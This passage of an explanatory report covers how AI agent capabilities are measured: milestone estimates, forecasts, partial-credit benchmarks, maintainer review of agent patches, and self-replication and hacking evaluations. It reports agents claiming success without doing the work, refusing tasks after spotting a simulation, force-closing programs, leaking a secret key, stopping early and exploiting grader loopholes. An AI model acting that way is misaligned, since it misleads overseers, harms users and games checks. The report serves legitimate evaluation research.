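where each factor is the chance of passing a milestone after passing the one before. To measure a factor, the tester starts the agent from a prepared state in which the earlier work is already done. DeepMind prepared these states from solutions written by people.

Suppose a task has four milestones with success rates of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The success rate for the whole task is their product, 0.3%. A tester who makes 100 complete runs has about a 75% chance of seeing no successes, and needs about 1,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With 100 attempts at each milestone, the tester can expect 50, 30, 20 and 10 passes, which is enough to estimate each rate.

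With N attempts at each milestone, the estimate's relative variance (its variance divided by the square of the true rate) is roughly the sum of (1/pᵢ − 1)/N. With N complete runs, the relative variance is (1/p − 1)/N. In the example, these are 16.3/N and 332.3/N. The 400 milestone attempts therefore give a typical error of about 40% of the true rate, and matching that would take about 2,000 complete runs. Those runs would involve about 3,400 milestone attempts even if the tester stopped each run at its first failure.

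If the agent can't pass a milestone at all, Phuong and colleagues use a method called expert best-of-N. The model writes N candidates for each message, software sorts them by the probability the model gives them, and an expert picks the first one that would make progress. Picking the candidate at position i multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first candidate, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

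A single guided run can produce an estimate this way, but it may be a bad one. Suppose each milestone in the example takes one message, and the expert has to go down to positions 2, 3, 5 and 10, roughly where the first useful candidate would be on average in an unsorted list. The estimate is then 1 in 237,600, about 700 times too low. Averaging over many guided runs would still give a result about four times too low.

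### Ten tasks with known success rates

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) prove in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that milestones make an estimate more precise. To check whether the estimate is also accurate, they tried both shortcuts on ten tasks that agents complete often enough to measure directly. In one task, the agent calculates how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run the distance to the Moon. In another, it follows a trail of puzzles through a set of folders. GPT-3.5 did four of the tasks and GPT-4o did six.

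The researchers made 100 complete runs of each task, 100 attempts at each milestone and three expert-guided runs with 16 candidates per message. They started later milestones from the model's own successful work instead of a human solution. They graded the complete runs twice, once requiring every intermediate answer to be right and in order, and once checking only the final answer.

| Task | Milestones | All answers right, in order | Final answer right | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
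|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 1% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Debugging program | 2 | 30% | 40% | 36% | 5% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 20% | 25% | 18% | 0% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 72% | 76% | 67% | 14% |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 38% | 48% | 32% | 2% |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 46% | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Food sales | 2 | 73% | 95% | 77% | 6% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 27% | 29% | 25% | 2% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 58% | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
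| Double then double | 8 | 96% | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |

Under the strict grading, only one task's measured success rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% interval. When only the final answer counted, all ten estimates were too low, and seven measured rates fell outside their intervals. Two of those seven, marathon pace and Collatz sequence, missed by less than two percentage points, which is within the sampling error of 100 runs. But agents completed the scavenger hunt twice as often as the method estimated.

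The expert method was much worse. Its estimates never exceeded 14% and had little relation to the true rates.

### Why the estimates were too low

In a third of the scavenger hunts, the agent reached the right final answer without passing every milestone, because at least one intermediate answer was missing, wrong or out of order. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks that suit the method, because each part depends on the one before. An agent could fix several bugs in a large program in almost any order, so requiring a fixed sequence of milestones there would exclude more of the possible successes.

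Alternative routes matter most when the planned route is very unlikely to work. If the task estimated at 0.3% also has a shortcut that works 2% of the time, the true success rate is at least 2%, but the milestone estimate is still 0.3%.

Milestones can also depend on one another. Suppose an agent understands its task in half of its runs and passes each of four milestones 90% of the time in those runs, but only 10% of the time in the others. It completes the task in 33% of its runs. But if the tester measures each milestone in fresh runs from a prepared state, each has a success rate of 50%, and the product is 6%. This estimate is too low because an agent that has passed the first milestone itself probably understands the task, while an agent started from a prepared state understands it only half the time.

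Starting from the agent's own work avoids this problem but can leave too few distinct starting points. On the agent-script task, only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions. The 100 attempts at the second milestone started from those seven solutions, so they provided less information than the interval calculation assumed. When the researchers started from a human solution instead, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%. The measured rate of 1% comes from one success in 100 runs, so it's hard to say which estimate was closer.

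A simpler flaw in the expert method is that picking the first candidate message halves the estimate, even if every candidate would work. In "double then double", the agent submits 1, doubles it, submits the result and so on. GPT-3.5 did this correctly 96% of the time, but the expert method's estimate was 0.4%. The formula gives the same figure for eight first picks in a row, since (1/2)⁸ is 0.39%.

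The researchers also tried having the expert count how many candidate messages would make progress, so that an easy message would barely lower the estimate. This gave an estimated success rate of 98% for "double then double", but only 24% for freon volume, which the agent got right 91% of the time.

Højmark and colleagues suggest borrowing better methods from the statistics of rare events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies one such method to single outputs with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Like milestone-based estimation, the method multiplies conditional probabilities, but software sets the intermediate levels as it runs, so nobody has to define milestones. The paper estimates the chance that one particular token ranks highest, which is far simpler than estimating the chance that an agent's run succeeds.

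### When every attempt fails

The milestone method can produce a very small upper limit on an agent's chance of success even if the agent never passes a milestone. For a task called "Implement paper", Phuong and colleagues ran two Gemini 1.0 models ten times from the start of each of four milestones, and every run failed. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports that Phuong and colleagues put the upper limit on the chance of completing the task in one trial at less than one in 2,700, at a 97.5% level.

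Most of that reassurance comes from the assumptions. Phuong and colleagues treated every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the test. Under that assumption, forty failed runs of the whole task would give an upper limit of about 8.6%. The milestone limit is more than 200 times lower because the method multiplies four uncertain rates as if they were unrelated. A shared cause, such as a misunderstanding that affects the whole run, could invalidate that multiplication. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a result from reliability engineering showing that testing the parts separately gives no stronger guarantee than testing the whole if the parts can depend on each other in any way.

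A limit for one trial also doesn't account for repeated attempts. An attacker who has stolen a password still has it after the next step fails. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing each of four milestones and gets 50 tries in total, each at one milestone. If every failure sends it back to the start, its chance of finishing is about one in two million. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about one in 600.

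Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed the forty failures to account for whether a failure erases the agent's progress. The record supports the claim that the risk of completion is at most 1% for up to 185 attempts if failures erase all progress, but for only ten if the agent keeps it. Both figures assume that the agent can't skip a milestone and that it does no better from states it reaches itself than from prepared ones. Testing only from prepared states can't check either assumption.

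Even with complete runs, n runs per task generally can't determine the success rate over more than n attempts, however many tasks there are. Singh and Singh (2026) prove this in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. They also used public data with 10,000 answers per problem to test what could be inferred from only 16. With 16 answers per problem, the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts was uncertain by a factor of between 1.5 and more than 2,600, depending on the benchmark and model. A forecaster can get a single number by assuming how difficulty varies between problems, but the forecast's accuracy then depends on that assumption.

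### Forecasting from earlier models

Forecasters can also extrapolate from the scores of earlier models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses a straight line to predict a model's Chatbot Arena rating from its release date, then an S-shaped curve to predict its benchmark score from that rating. Chatbot Arena ratings come from people voting for the better of two answers. In a test on 38 older models, the typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predictions made directly from the release date.

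In February 2025 they forecast the January 2026 scores of a simple agent and of the best public harness. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the actual scores at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people.

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple agent | Forecast, best harness | Survey median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
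| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert) | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was six points too high, and the one for Cybench was 16 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method left out gains from letting models reason for longer, which may explain some of the Cybench shortfall. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems, but it passed the expert level about a year before their central estimate of December 2026.

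Agents also reached the top score on Cybench early. Pimpale and colleagues expected them to score 90% around December 2026, with an interval that began in April. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the first model to complete every task was Claude Mythos, which Anthropic gave to partners in April.

These forecasts of average scores are reasonable, but they don't help much with a single task that no model has completed. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by David Owen, which found that scores averaged over many tasks were predictable but scores on individual tasks were not. An error of 9.5 points is also too large to distinguish a 1% success rate from 0.0001%. Yet under the S-shaped curve, if ratings rise steadily, a model at 0.0001% would take three times as long to reach a 50% success rate as a model at 1%.

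### False comfort and false alarm

Some evaluators test the parts of a dangerous task without multiplying the results into a probability for the whole task. UK AISI's *RepliBench* tests whether agents can perform the steps needed to copy themselves across the internet, such as obtaining model weights and renting computers. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each task. Allowing ten attempts makes this a generous measure, since an agent with a 7% chance of success per attempt has more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

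AISI treats failure on the parts as evidence that a model can't replicate, but doesn't treat success on all of them as proof that it can. The evidence from failure is weaker if the agent can get around the missing part. For example, every model failed a simulated identity check, but a human accomplice could pass one on a model's behalf. Models also sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to ability, such as refusing a task after noticing that it was a simulation, or reporting success without doing anything. AISI still took the partial successes as a warning that the full ability "could soon emerge".

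*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) tested the whole task and reported that existing systems could already do it. This doesn't contradict RepliBench's results, because the settings differed. But testing only the parts would not have given an evaluator a complete run to learn from.

Google DeepMind uses success on parts of a task as an early warning. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges that each test one hacking skill, but none of 13 that simulate a whole attack. The 11 successes put the model above an alert threshold, which means it may reach a dangerous level of capability before its next assessment. DeepMind cited the 13 failures as confirmation that the model hadn't reached that level yet.

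The two scores conflict less than they appear to, because DeepMind counts a challenge as solved if any of 10 to 200 attempts succeeds. An agent with a 2% success rate would almost certainly pass that test in 200 attempts, but it would complete an attack with four such stages only about once in six million tries. The alarm was still reasonable because the skills were improving quickly. Gemini 2.0 Flash had solved none of the 12 hard challenges, and the Gemini 2.5 models had solved six. About a year after the Gemini 3 Pro report, GPT-6.2 Astra completed every run on AISI's hardest range.

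Partial progress predicts completion best when a task has one practical route and the agent completes each part at least occasionally. Setting up a Bitcoin wallet, one of DeepMind's tasks, comes close to this case because its steps can hardly be done in another order. Writing a computer worm is far from it, and Phuong and colleagues found it hard even to define milestones for that task.

If an agent has never passed one of the milestones, high scores on the others can't show how likely it is to complete the task. Suppose it passes three milestones 90% of the time and fails all ten attempts at the fourth. Ten failures can't rule out a success rate of 26% on that milestone, so the agent's chance of completing the task could be anywhere from zero to 19%. More runs on the first three would hardly narrow that range, but ninety more failures at the fourth would lower the upper limit to about 2%.

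## Office and computer-use tasks scored by checkpoints

The milestone method multiplies the success rates of a task's parts. Benchmarks of office and computer work usually add the parts up instead, in several ways. AgentBoard, a 2024 collection of agent tasks, reported a progress rate, which on many of its tasks is the largest share of subgoals the agent has met at any point in the run. TheAgentCompany, released in December 2024, tests agents on the work of a simulated software company. Half of its score is the fraction of checkpoint points the agent earns, and the agent gets the other half only if it completes the task. An agent with nine of ten points therefore scores 45%, and earning the tenth would raise its score to 100%.

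### Half the credit, a fifth of the tasks

The 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must submit an expense claim by reading the company's guide, finding receipts in an email account, matching them with bank charges and recovering the employee's details from an earlier report. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the claim should contain. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, which Epoch AI says are weighted. The agent completes a task only if it meets all of them.

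The table shows results with a limit of 500 steps, mostly at each model's highest reasoning setting. "Batched" means the model could make several tool calls before looking at the screen again.

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Average score on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
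| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.5% | 49.3% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.9% | 49.1% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | 18% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | 19% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. If an agent completes a share c of the tasks and averages a score of u on the rest, its partial score is c + (1 − c)u. Every completed task raises both the completion rate and the partial score, so the two aren't separate measurements.

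With batching, Opus 4.7 completed more tasks than GPT-5.5 but had a slightly lower partial score, because GPT-5.5 got further on the tasks it didn't finish. TheAgentCompany's formula would put Opus 4.7 ahead, by 33.6% to 31.3%, as would any formula that gives completion more than about a tenth of the weight. Neither lead is reliable, because the models differ by only five or six completed tasks and 0.6 points of partial credit.

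The ranking also depends on the step limit. On the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, a partner in the benchmark, GPT-5.5 and unbatched Opus 4.7 both completed 13% of the tasks with a limit of 300 steps, but GPT-5.5 led on partial credit, 49.5% to 39.8%. Raising the limit to 500 steps increased Opus 4.7's partial score by nine points but its completions by only one task. Similarly, Sonnet 4.6's partial score rose from 33.9% at medium thinking effort to 41.5% at maximum, while its completions fell from ten tasks to nine.

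Errors of detail explain much of the gap between partial credit and completion. In an analysis of four models, 84% to 95% of runs ended in a plausible or partly complete state with something wrong, such as a value or a file format. In at least three-quarters of the runs, the agent stopped or declared the task done too early. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes.

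In percentage points, the strong agents' partial scores are spread almost as widely as their completion rates, although the benchmark's paper describes the partial scores as a tight band, far above the spread in completion. From Sonnet 4.6 to the best Opus 4.8 run, the partial score rises by 13 points and the completion rate by 12. The rise in completion looks larger because the rate starts lower, so a 12-point gain multiplies it by two and a half.

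### Four scores for one slide deck

*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) reports four scores for the same runs. Its benchmark, KNOWS, has 110 tasks in which an agent searches the live web and turns what it finds into a Google document, spreadsheet or slide deck. The designers estimate that a task takes a person more than two hours on average.

A checkpoint in KNOWS is a group of related checks. A task has about six checkpoints and 25 checks on average. If a task has C checkpoints and the agent passes kⱼ of the Sⱼ checks in checkpoint j, the four scores are as follows.

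| Score | Formula for one task |
|---|---|
| Success rate | 1 if kⱼ = Sⱼ for every checkpoint, otherwise 0 |
| Successful checkpoints | (number of checkpoints with kⱼ = Sⱼ)/C |
| Checkpoint fraction | (1/C) × Σ(kⱼ/Sⱼ) |
| Fraction of checks passed | Σkⱼ/ΣSⱼ |

The checkpoint fraction weights every checkpoint equally, while the fraction of checks passed gives more weight to checkpoints with more checks.

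In one KNOWS task, the agent prepares a presentation on the history of video games for a class of 12-year-olds. There are six checks for the title slide, eight for the text of the content slides, four for the summary slide and four for the images. Suppose one agent's deck, A, passes every check on the title, summary and images but fails every check on the text, while another agent's deck, B, has a few flaws in every part.

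| | Deck A | Deck B |
|---|---|---|
| Title slide | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Text of content slides | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Summary slide | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Images | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| **Success rate** | 0% | 0% |
| **Successful checkpoints** | 75% | 0% |
| **Checkpoint fraction** | 75% | 74% |
| **Fraction of checks passed** | 64% | 77% |

Deck A scores much higher on successful checkpoints, the two decks score almost the same on the checkpoint fraction, and deck B scores higher on the fraction of checks passed. A teacher would probably prefer deck B, since correcting five flaws is quicker than writing the text of the presentation. But that could change if one of the flaws were hard to fix, and none of the formulas measures how hard a flaw is to fix.

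The actual results also depend heavily on the formula.

| Agent | Success rate | Successful checkpoints | Checkpoint fraction | Fraction of checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet (Perplexity's AI browser, with Opus 4.7) | 2.7% | 35.4% | 70.0% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with screenshots | 0% | 21.8% | 49.5% | 46.7% |
| ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI's AI browser) | 0% | 21.6% | 45.4% | 40.6% |
| Opus 4.7 with screenshots | 0% | 16.7% | 42.5% | 39.1% |
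| GPT-5.5, text only | 0% | 20.6% | 41.9% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, text only | 0% | 12.6% | 31.1% | 26.4% |
| Opus 4.7, text only | 0% | 6.4% | 17.0% | 13.6% |

Six of the seven agents have a success rate of zero. The partial scores separate them, and on those scores Opus 4.7 does far better in Comet than in the researchers' own harness. But the order of two agents depends on which partial score is used, as it did with the decks. The text-only GPT-5.5 finished more whole checkpoints than Opus 4.7 with screenshots, while Opus 4.7 was slightly ahead on both looser scores.

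Comet completed three of 110 tasks, all of them documents, which is more than its partial scores would suggest. An agent that passed each of 25 checks with a probability of 65%, independently of the others, would complete a task only about once in 48,000 attempts. Comet's failures must therefore cluster in some tasks. Even so, as with the 20-step task, the success rate may stay low for a long time while agents improve.

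### When the partial score leaves out a requirement

*HeLM* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot arm on jobs that need memory, such as pressing a button a set number of times or wiping a window while keeping track of which parts are done. The subtask score is the fraction of required actions that the robot completes. To count as a strict success, the robot must complete all of them in the right order and stop when it has finished.

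| System | Subtask score | Strict success |
|---|---|---|
| HeLM, which keeps a written record of progress | 85.7% | 81.3% |
| Same design, with stored images instead of text | 72.9% | 29.3% |
| Robot model with a compressed memory | 39.5% | 0% |
| Robot model without memory | 16.7% | 0% |

The ranking of the systems stays the same under strict scoring, but HeLM's lead over the image-based version grows from 13 points to 52. This is partly because strict scoring requires several successes in a row, and partly because the subtask score ignores order and stopping, which the weaker systems couldn't handle. A robot that presses the button three times as instructed and then keeps pressing it has completed every required action but still failed the task. The two lowest-ranked systems got the order wrong and failed to stop in every trial.

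The large drop in the strict score is therefore informative for these tasks. Partial credit would have shown it too if the researchers had counted stopping at the right time as a subtask.

### Objections to partial credit

An agent can earn a respectable partial score from the easy parts of a task. In KNOWS, Comet passed 83% of exact-match checks but only 61% of those on document structure. One of its slide decks passed 59% of its checks but fully met only 14% of its checkpoints, and Gill and colleagues judge it practically unusable. *OSWorld 2.0* tries to prevent this by having two people do every task themselves and then confirm that the checkpoints cover the main work, that the weights are balanced and that an agent can't earn points for trivial progress.

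A stricter remedy is a gate, which sets the whole score to zero unless some precondition holds:

score = g × (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ)

Here each c is 1 if the agent meets that checkpoint and 0 if it doesn't, the weights w add up to 1, and g is 1 if the precondition holds and 0 if it doesn't. For the expense claim, the precondition might be that the agent has submitted a claim at all. KNOWS uses similar preconditions for single checks. For example, the agent can't earn credit for an image's position if the slide has no image.

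Designers can also use a gate to penalize harm, giving an agent no points if it causes a harmful side effect. In one *OSWorld 2.0* run, an agent published a software project with a secret access key still in it. The benchmark reports such side effects separately from the task score, so an agent can cause one and keep all its points.

But gates bring back the abrupt jumps in score that partial credit was meant to remove. Suppose an agent meets the precondition in 10% of its runs and earns 60% of the points when it does, for an average score of 6%. If a later version meets the precondition in 90% of its runs but is no better at anything else, its average score rises to 54%. Readers need the gate's pass rate to recognize that the jump came from one specific improvement.

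The weights are another problem, because the task alone doesn't determine them. Even a plain count of checks can weight some features more than others, since a feature with eight checks counts eight times as much as a feature with one. A single mistake can then lose an agent many points. Of Comet's 124 failures on one type of structural check, 84 came from one original task, for which it made a deck without the requested slide structure. Averaging within checkpoints first, as the checkpoint fraction does, limits this effect, but someone still has to decide what belongs in a checkpoint. The best remedy is to publish the separate results, so that others can test whether a ranking holds under different weights. For example, GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on partial credit disappeared with even a small weight on completion.

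Fixed checkpoints can also penalize an agent that finds a route the designers didn't foresee. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore checks only the final state, not the order of the work. Before release, its designers also ran several leading agents on each task to look for valid solutions that the grader would reject. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), by contrast, divides its tasks into an average of 9.2 subgoals and requires the agent to complete the earlier ones before attempting the later ones. This requirement is reasonable only when the later work depends on the earlier work.

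Checking only the final state also hides how the agent got there. In about a third of 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agent bypassed the visible interface, for example by forcing a program to close or calling a hidden function. Some users would welcome such a shortcut, but others would lose unsaved work. *OSWorld-Pro* also tracks the process, and found that Opus 5 sometimes spent more than 50 steps on irrelevant actions after meeting every subgoal.

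### Errors by the grader

Grading errors affect the strict score more when checklists are long. Gill and colleagues asked an expert to judge 100 individual checks, and the expert agreed with the automatic verdict 82% of the time. In a second sample, limited to checks judged by a language model, agreement was 89%. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel when many checks are averaged, but under the strict score a single false failure turns a complete success into a zero. If a grader had an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing each of 25 checks on a flawless document, the document would pass them all only 28% of the time.

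Graders rejecting correct documents is probably not the main cause of the near-zero success rates in KNOWS, because the designers completed every task themselves and corrected the graders until their own documents passed every check. The graders may still reject an agent's document that is correct in a different way, so the results could be missing a few successes.

*OSWorld 2.0* limits the problem by using ordinary code wherever it can. Language models determine less than 12% of the total score and never more than half of the score for any one task. They answer yes-or-no questions instead of giving marks, and the designers test each question on both correct results and wrong ones that look similar. On results from 20 tasks, the judgments of the model used in the paper's main experiments matched people's on 98.5% of these checkpoints.

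Outside teams don't always use the same judge. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) presents a system for running agents on long tasks and tests it on *OSWorld 2.0*, using Qwen 3.7-Plus as the agent, the judge and the simulated user. A judge with the same weaknesses as the agent may miss its errors, which makes the result harder to compare with the official ones.

### Agents that collect points

The danger is greater if developers use partial credit to train an agent, because the agent learns to do whatever earns the most points. Suppose a cautious approach to a task always earns 80% of the points but never completes it. A more ambitious approach completes the task 60% of the time and earns 30% of the points otherwise, for an average of 72%. Training on partial credit would teach the agent to take the cautious approach and leave the task unfinished.

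TheAgentCompany's formula reverses this preference, because the cautious way would score 40% and the ambitious way would average 66%. A completion bonus therefore makes partial credit safer as a training target, while still giving some credit to an agent too weak to finish anything. That credit is the main reason to train on partial scores, since if every attempt scores zero, the scores don't show which attempts were better.

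A bonus doesn't help if the checkpoints are flawed. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the grader checks only the places along the way, an agent can earn credit for a driving route. The benchmark's designers look for such loopholes by reviewing agents' runs and having coding agents write tests that try to exploit the grader. They built the checkpoints for measurement, not as training rewards, but warn that agents may still learn to exploit quirks of the simulated websites over time.

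### Do partial scores rise more smoothly?

If pass/fail scoring exaggerates sudden progress, partial scores should rise early and completion should catch up later. The *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard shows this pattern in a mild form. From Qwen 3.7-Plus to GPT-5.5, completion rises by about a third of a point for each extra point of partial credit. The rate is about one point from GPT-5.5 to the lower of two results for Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort, and 1.4 points between the two Opus 5 results.

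| Model | Partial score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 21.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower result | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher result | 77.7% | 44.3% |

The completion rate speeds up relative to the partial-credit score, but far less than it would if each task consisted of 27 independent checkpoints. In that case, an agent that met each checkpoint 77.7% of the time would complete about one task in a thousand, not 44%. Tasks differ in difficulty and failures cluster, so agents fully complete some tasks while others are still half done. On this benchmark, pass/fail scoring has made progress look steeper, but not like a sudden jump from zero.

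This comparison is between models of different strength, so it is weak evidence of how the scores rise over time. The data are also poor. The two results for Opus 5 have the same effort and tool settings but differ by 13 points of completion, which is more than the difference between Opus 4.8 and the lower Opus 5 result. The leaderboard includes no explanation for the 13-point difference.

Results from the developers are also hard to compare. Steel, which tracks published scores, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% partial credit and 41.7% completion, but notes that Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading for that run. OpenAI tested its newer models on a subset of the tasks that works offline. The benchmark also has two releases, from June and August 2026, with different tasks and grading. Steel ranks models by partial score and the Snorkel leaderboard ranks them by completion, so their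 rankings can differ even when they use the same runs.

The cleanest comparison of successive models is between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, because the benchmark's designers ran both on the same release. Without batching, which lets the agent make several tool calls at once, the completion rate rose by 4.6 points and the partial score hardly changed. With batching, the partial score rose by 5.9 points and the completion rate by 2.4. Which score rose more therefore depended on batching, and two models are too few to show whether either score improves smoothly.

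## Work that passes its tests but cannot be used as delivered

Most software benchmarks count a task as complete if the agent's code passes a set of automated tests. An open-source project has a higher standard. Contributors submit each change as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge new code. The maintainers, who are responsible for the project's code, may reject a change that works because it is hard to read, lacks documentation or ignores the project's conventions.

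In August 2025, METR compared the two standards for its *Research Update* by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. In 38% of runs, the agent's code passed the tests those developers had written. The agent never saw the tests, and METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

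The researchers then reviewed 15 submissions by hand, including four that had passed the tests. None was ready to merge, and each had at least three of five kinds of defect.

| Defect | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or wrong | 89% | 75% |
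| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The four submissions in the last column score 100% on the tests and 0% on readiness to merge. If a submission earned a fifth of the points for each kind of defect it avoided, these four would average 35%.

METR also estimated how long a person would need to make each submission mergeable. The average was 42 minutes for all 15 and 26 minutes for the four that had passed, which implies about 48 minutes for the other 11. An average issue took 1.3 hours from scratch, three times as long as the 26 minutes, so on this measure the agent had done about two-thirds of the work on those four. These estimates are very rough. METR's staff made them by comparing the agent's code with the human version, and the four issues may have been shorter than average.

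Four submissions are also too few to show that passing code is never mergeable. With zero of four mergeable, the true rate could still be as high as 53% at 95% confidence.

### What maintainers turned down

In March 2026, METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues graded by tests. The maintainers worked on three of the benchmark's projects and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

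The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good patches from agents as often as good patches from people, which is plausible but untested.

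The second test was easier, so the change from none mergeable in 2025 to about half in 2026 is not evidence that the models improved. The human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the first study. In 2026, METR also asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a defect in all four passing submissions in 2025.

The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable. If a rating above 80% counts as a pass, the unadjusted gap between the test and maintainer pass rates shrinks from 35 percentage points to 24. But more human patches also pass at this lower threshold (about 85%), so the agents' scores relative to people hardly change.

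Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests taken from pull requests may be too strict, because developers write them to check one particular change rather than every valid solution. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at 31 patches for 27 issues that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue.

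### What newer models got better at

The reasons for rejection differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 51 patches that passed the tests, up from 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Maintainers would have merged many more of its patches, but they also found more that passed the tests without properly solving the issue.

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the number of issues on which the model passed the tests rose again, to 60, but the number of patches that maintainers would merge hardly changed. Many issues moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then passed the tests on just three more issues than Opus 4, and its main improvement was in code quality. Test results alone would therefore show clear progress in the first step and very little in the second, while merge decisions alone would show the reverse.

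Merge rates also rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but this is weak evidence of a growing gap. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

The newest model in the study is from 2025, so the results don't show how often maintainers would merge code from late-2026 models. Each agent also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review. METR expects that better instructions or feedback could fix many of the remaining problems.

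### Research work graded by hand

Much office work has no automated tests. The research group Epoch AI grades agents by hand on tasks its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

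In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) score AI work by the share of rubric items it meets, using the items Epoch would use to judge an employee. At 100%, Epoch would be willing to automate the task. They report an average of 65% for the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but still count the tasks as failed because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work if an employee had submitted it. They also warn that 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, since the items the models meet may be the easier ones.

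Newer models did no better on the strict standard in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Fable 5.2's work therefore scores 82% with partial credit but zero if it must meet the employee standard. Two Claude models did meet the lower standard for a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

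A score of zero on so few tasks doesn't show how far an agent is from completing them. If each task had ten rubric items and an agent had an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it would complete about one task in seven. On a set of 11 tasks, it would have about a one-in-five chance of completing none.

The zero completion rate also excludes a basic chart-making task. Hong and colleagues removed it from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a benchmark drops tasks as agents master them, its completion rate can stay near zero even as agents do more of the work.

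### The O-ring model

Hong and colleagues expect AI to have much more economic impact as it reaches the 100% threshold on more tasks. The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model shows why a final improvement can be worth so much. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

In the model, making a product takes n tasks. The quality of task i, written qᵢ, is the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, after someone has done that task. With the number of tasks and the amount of capital fixed, expected output is proportional to

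q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

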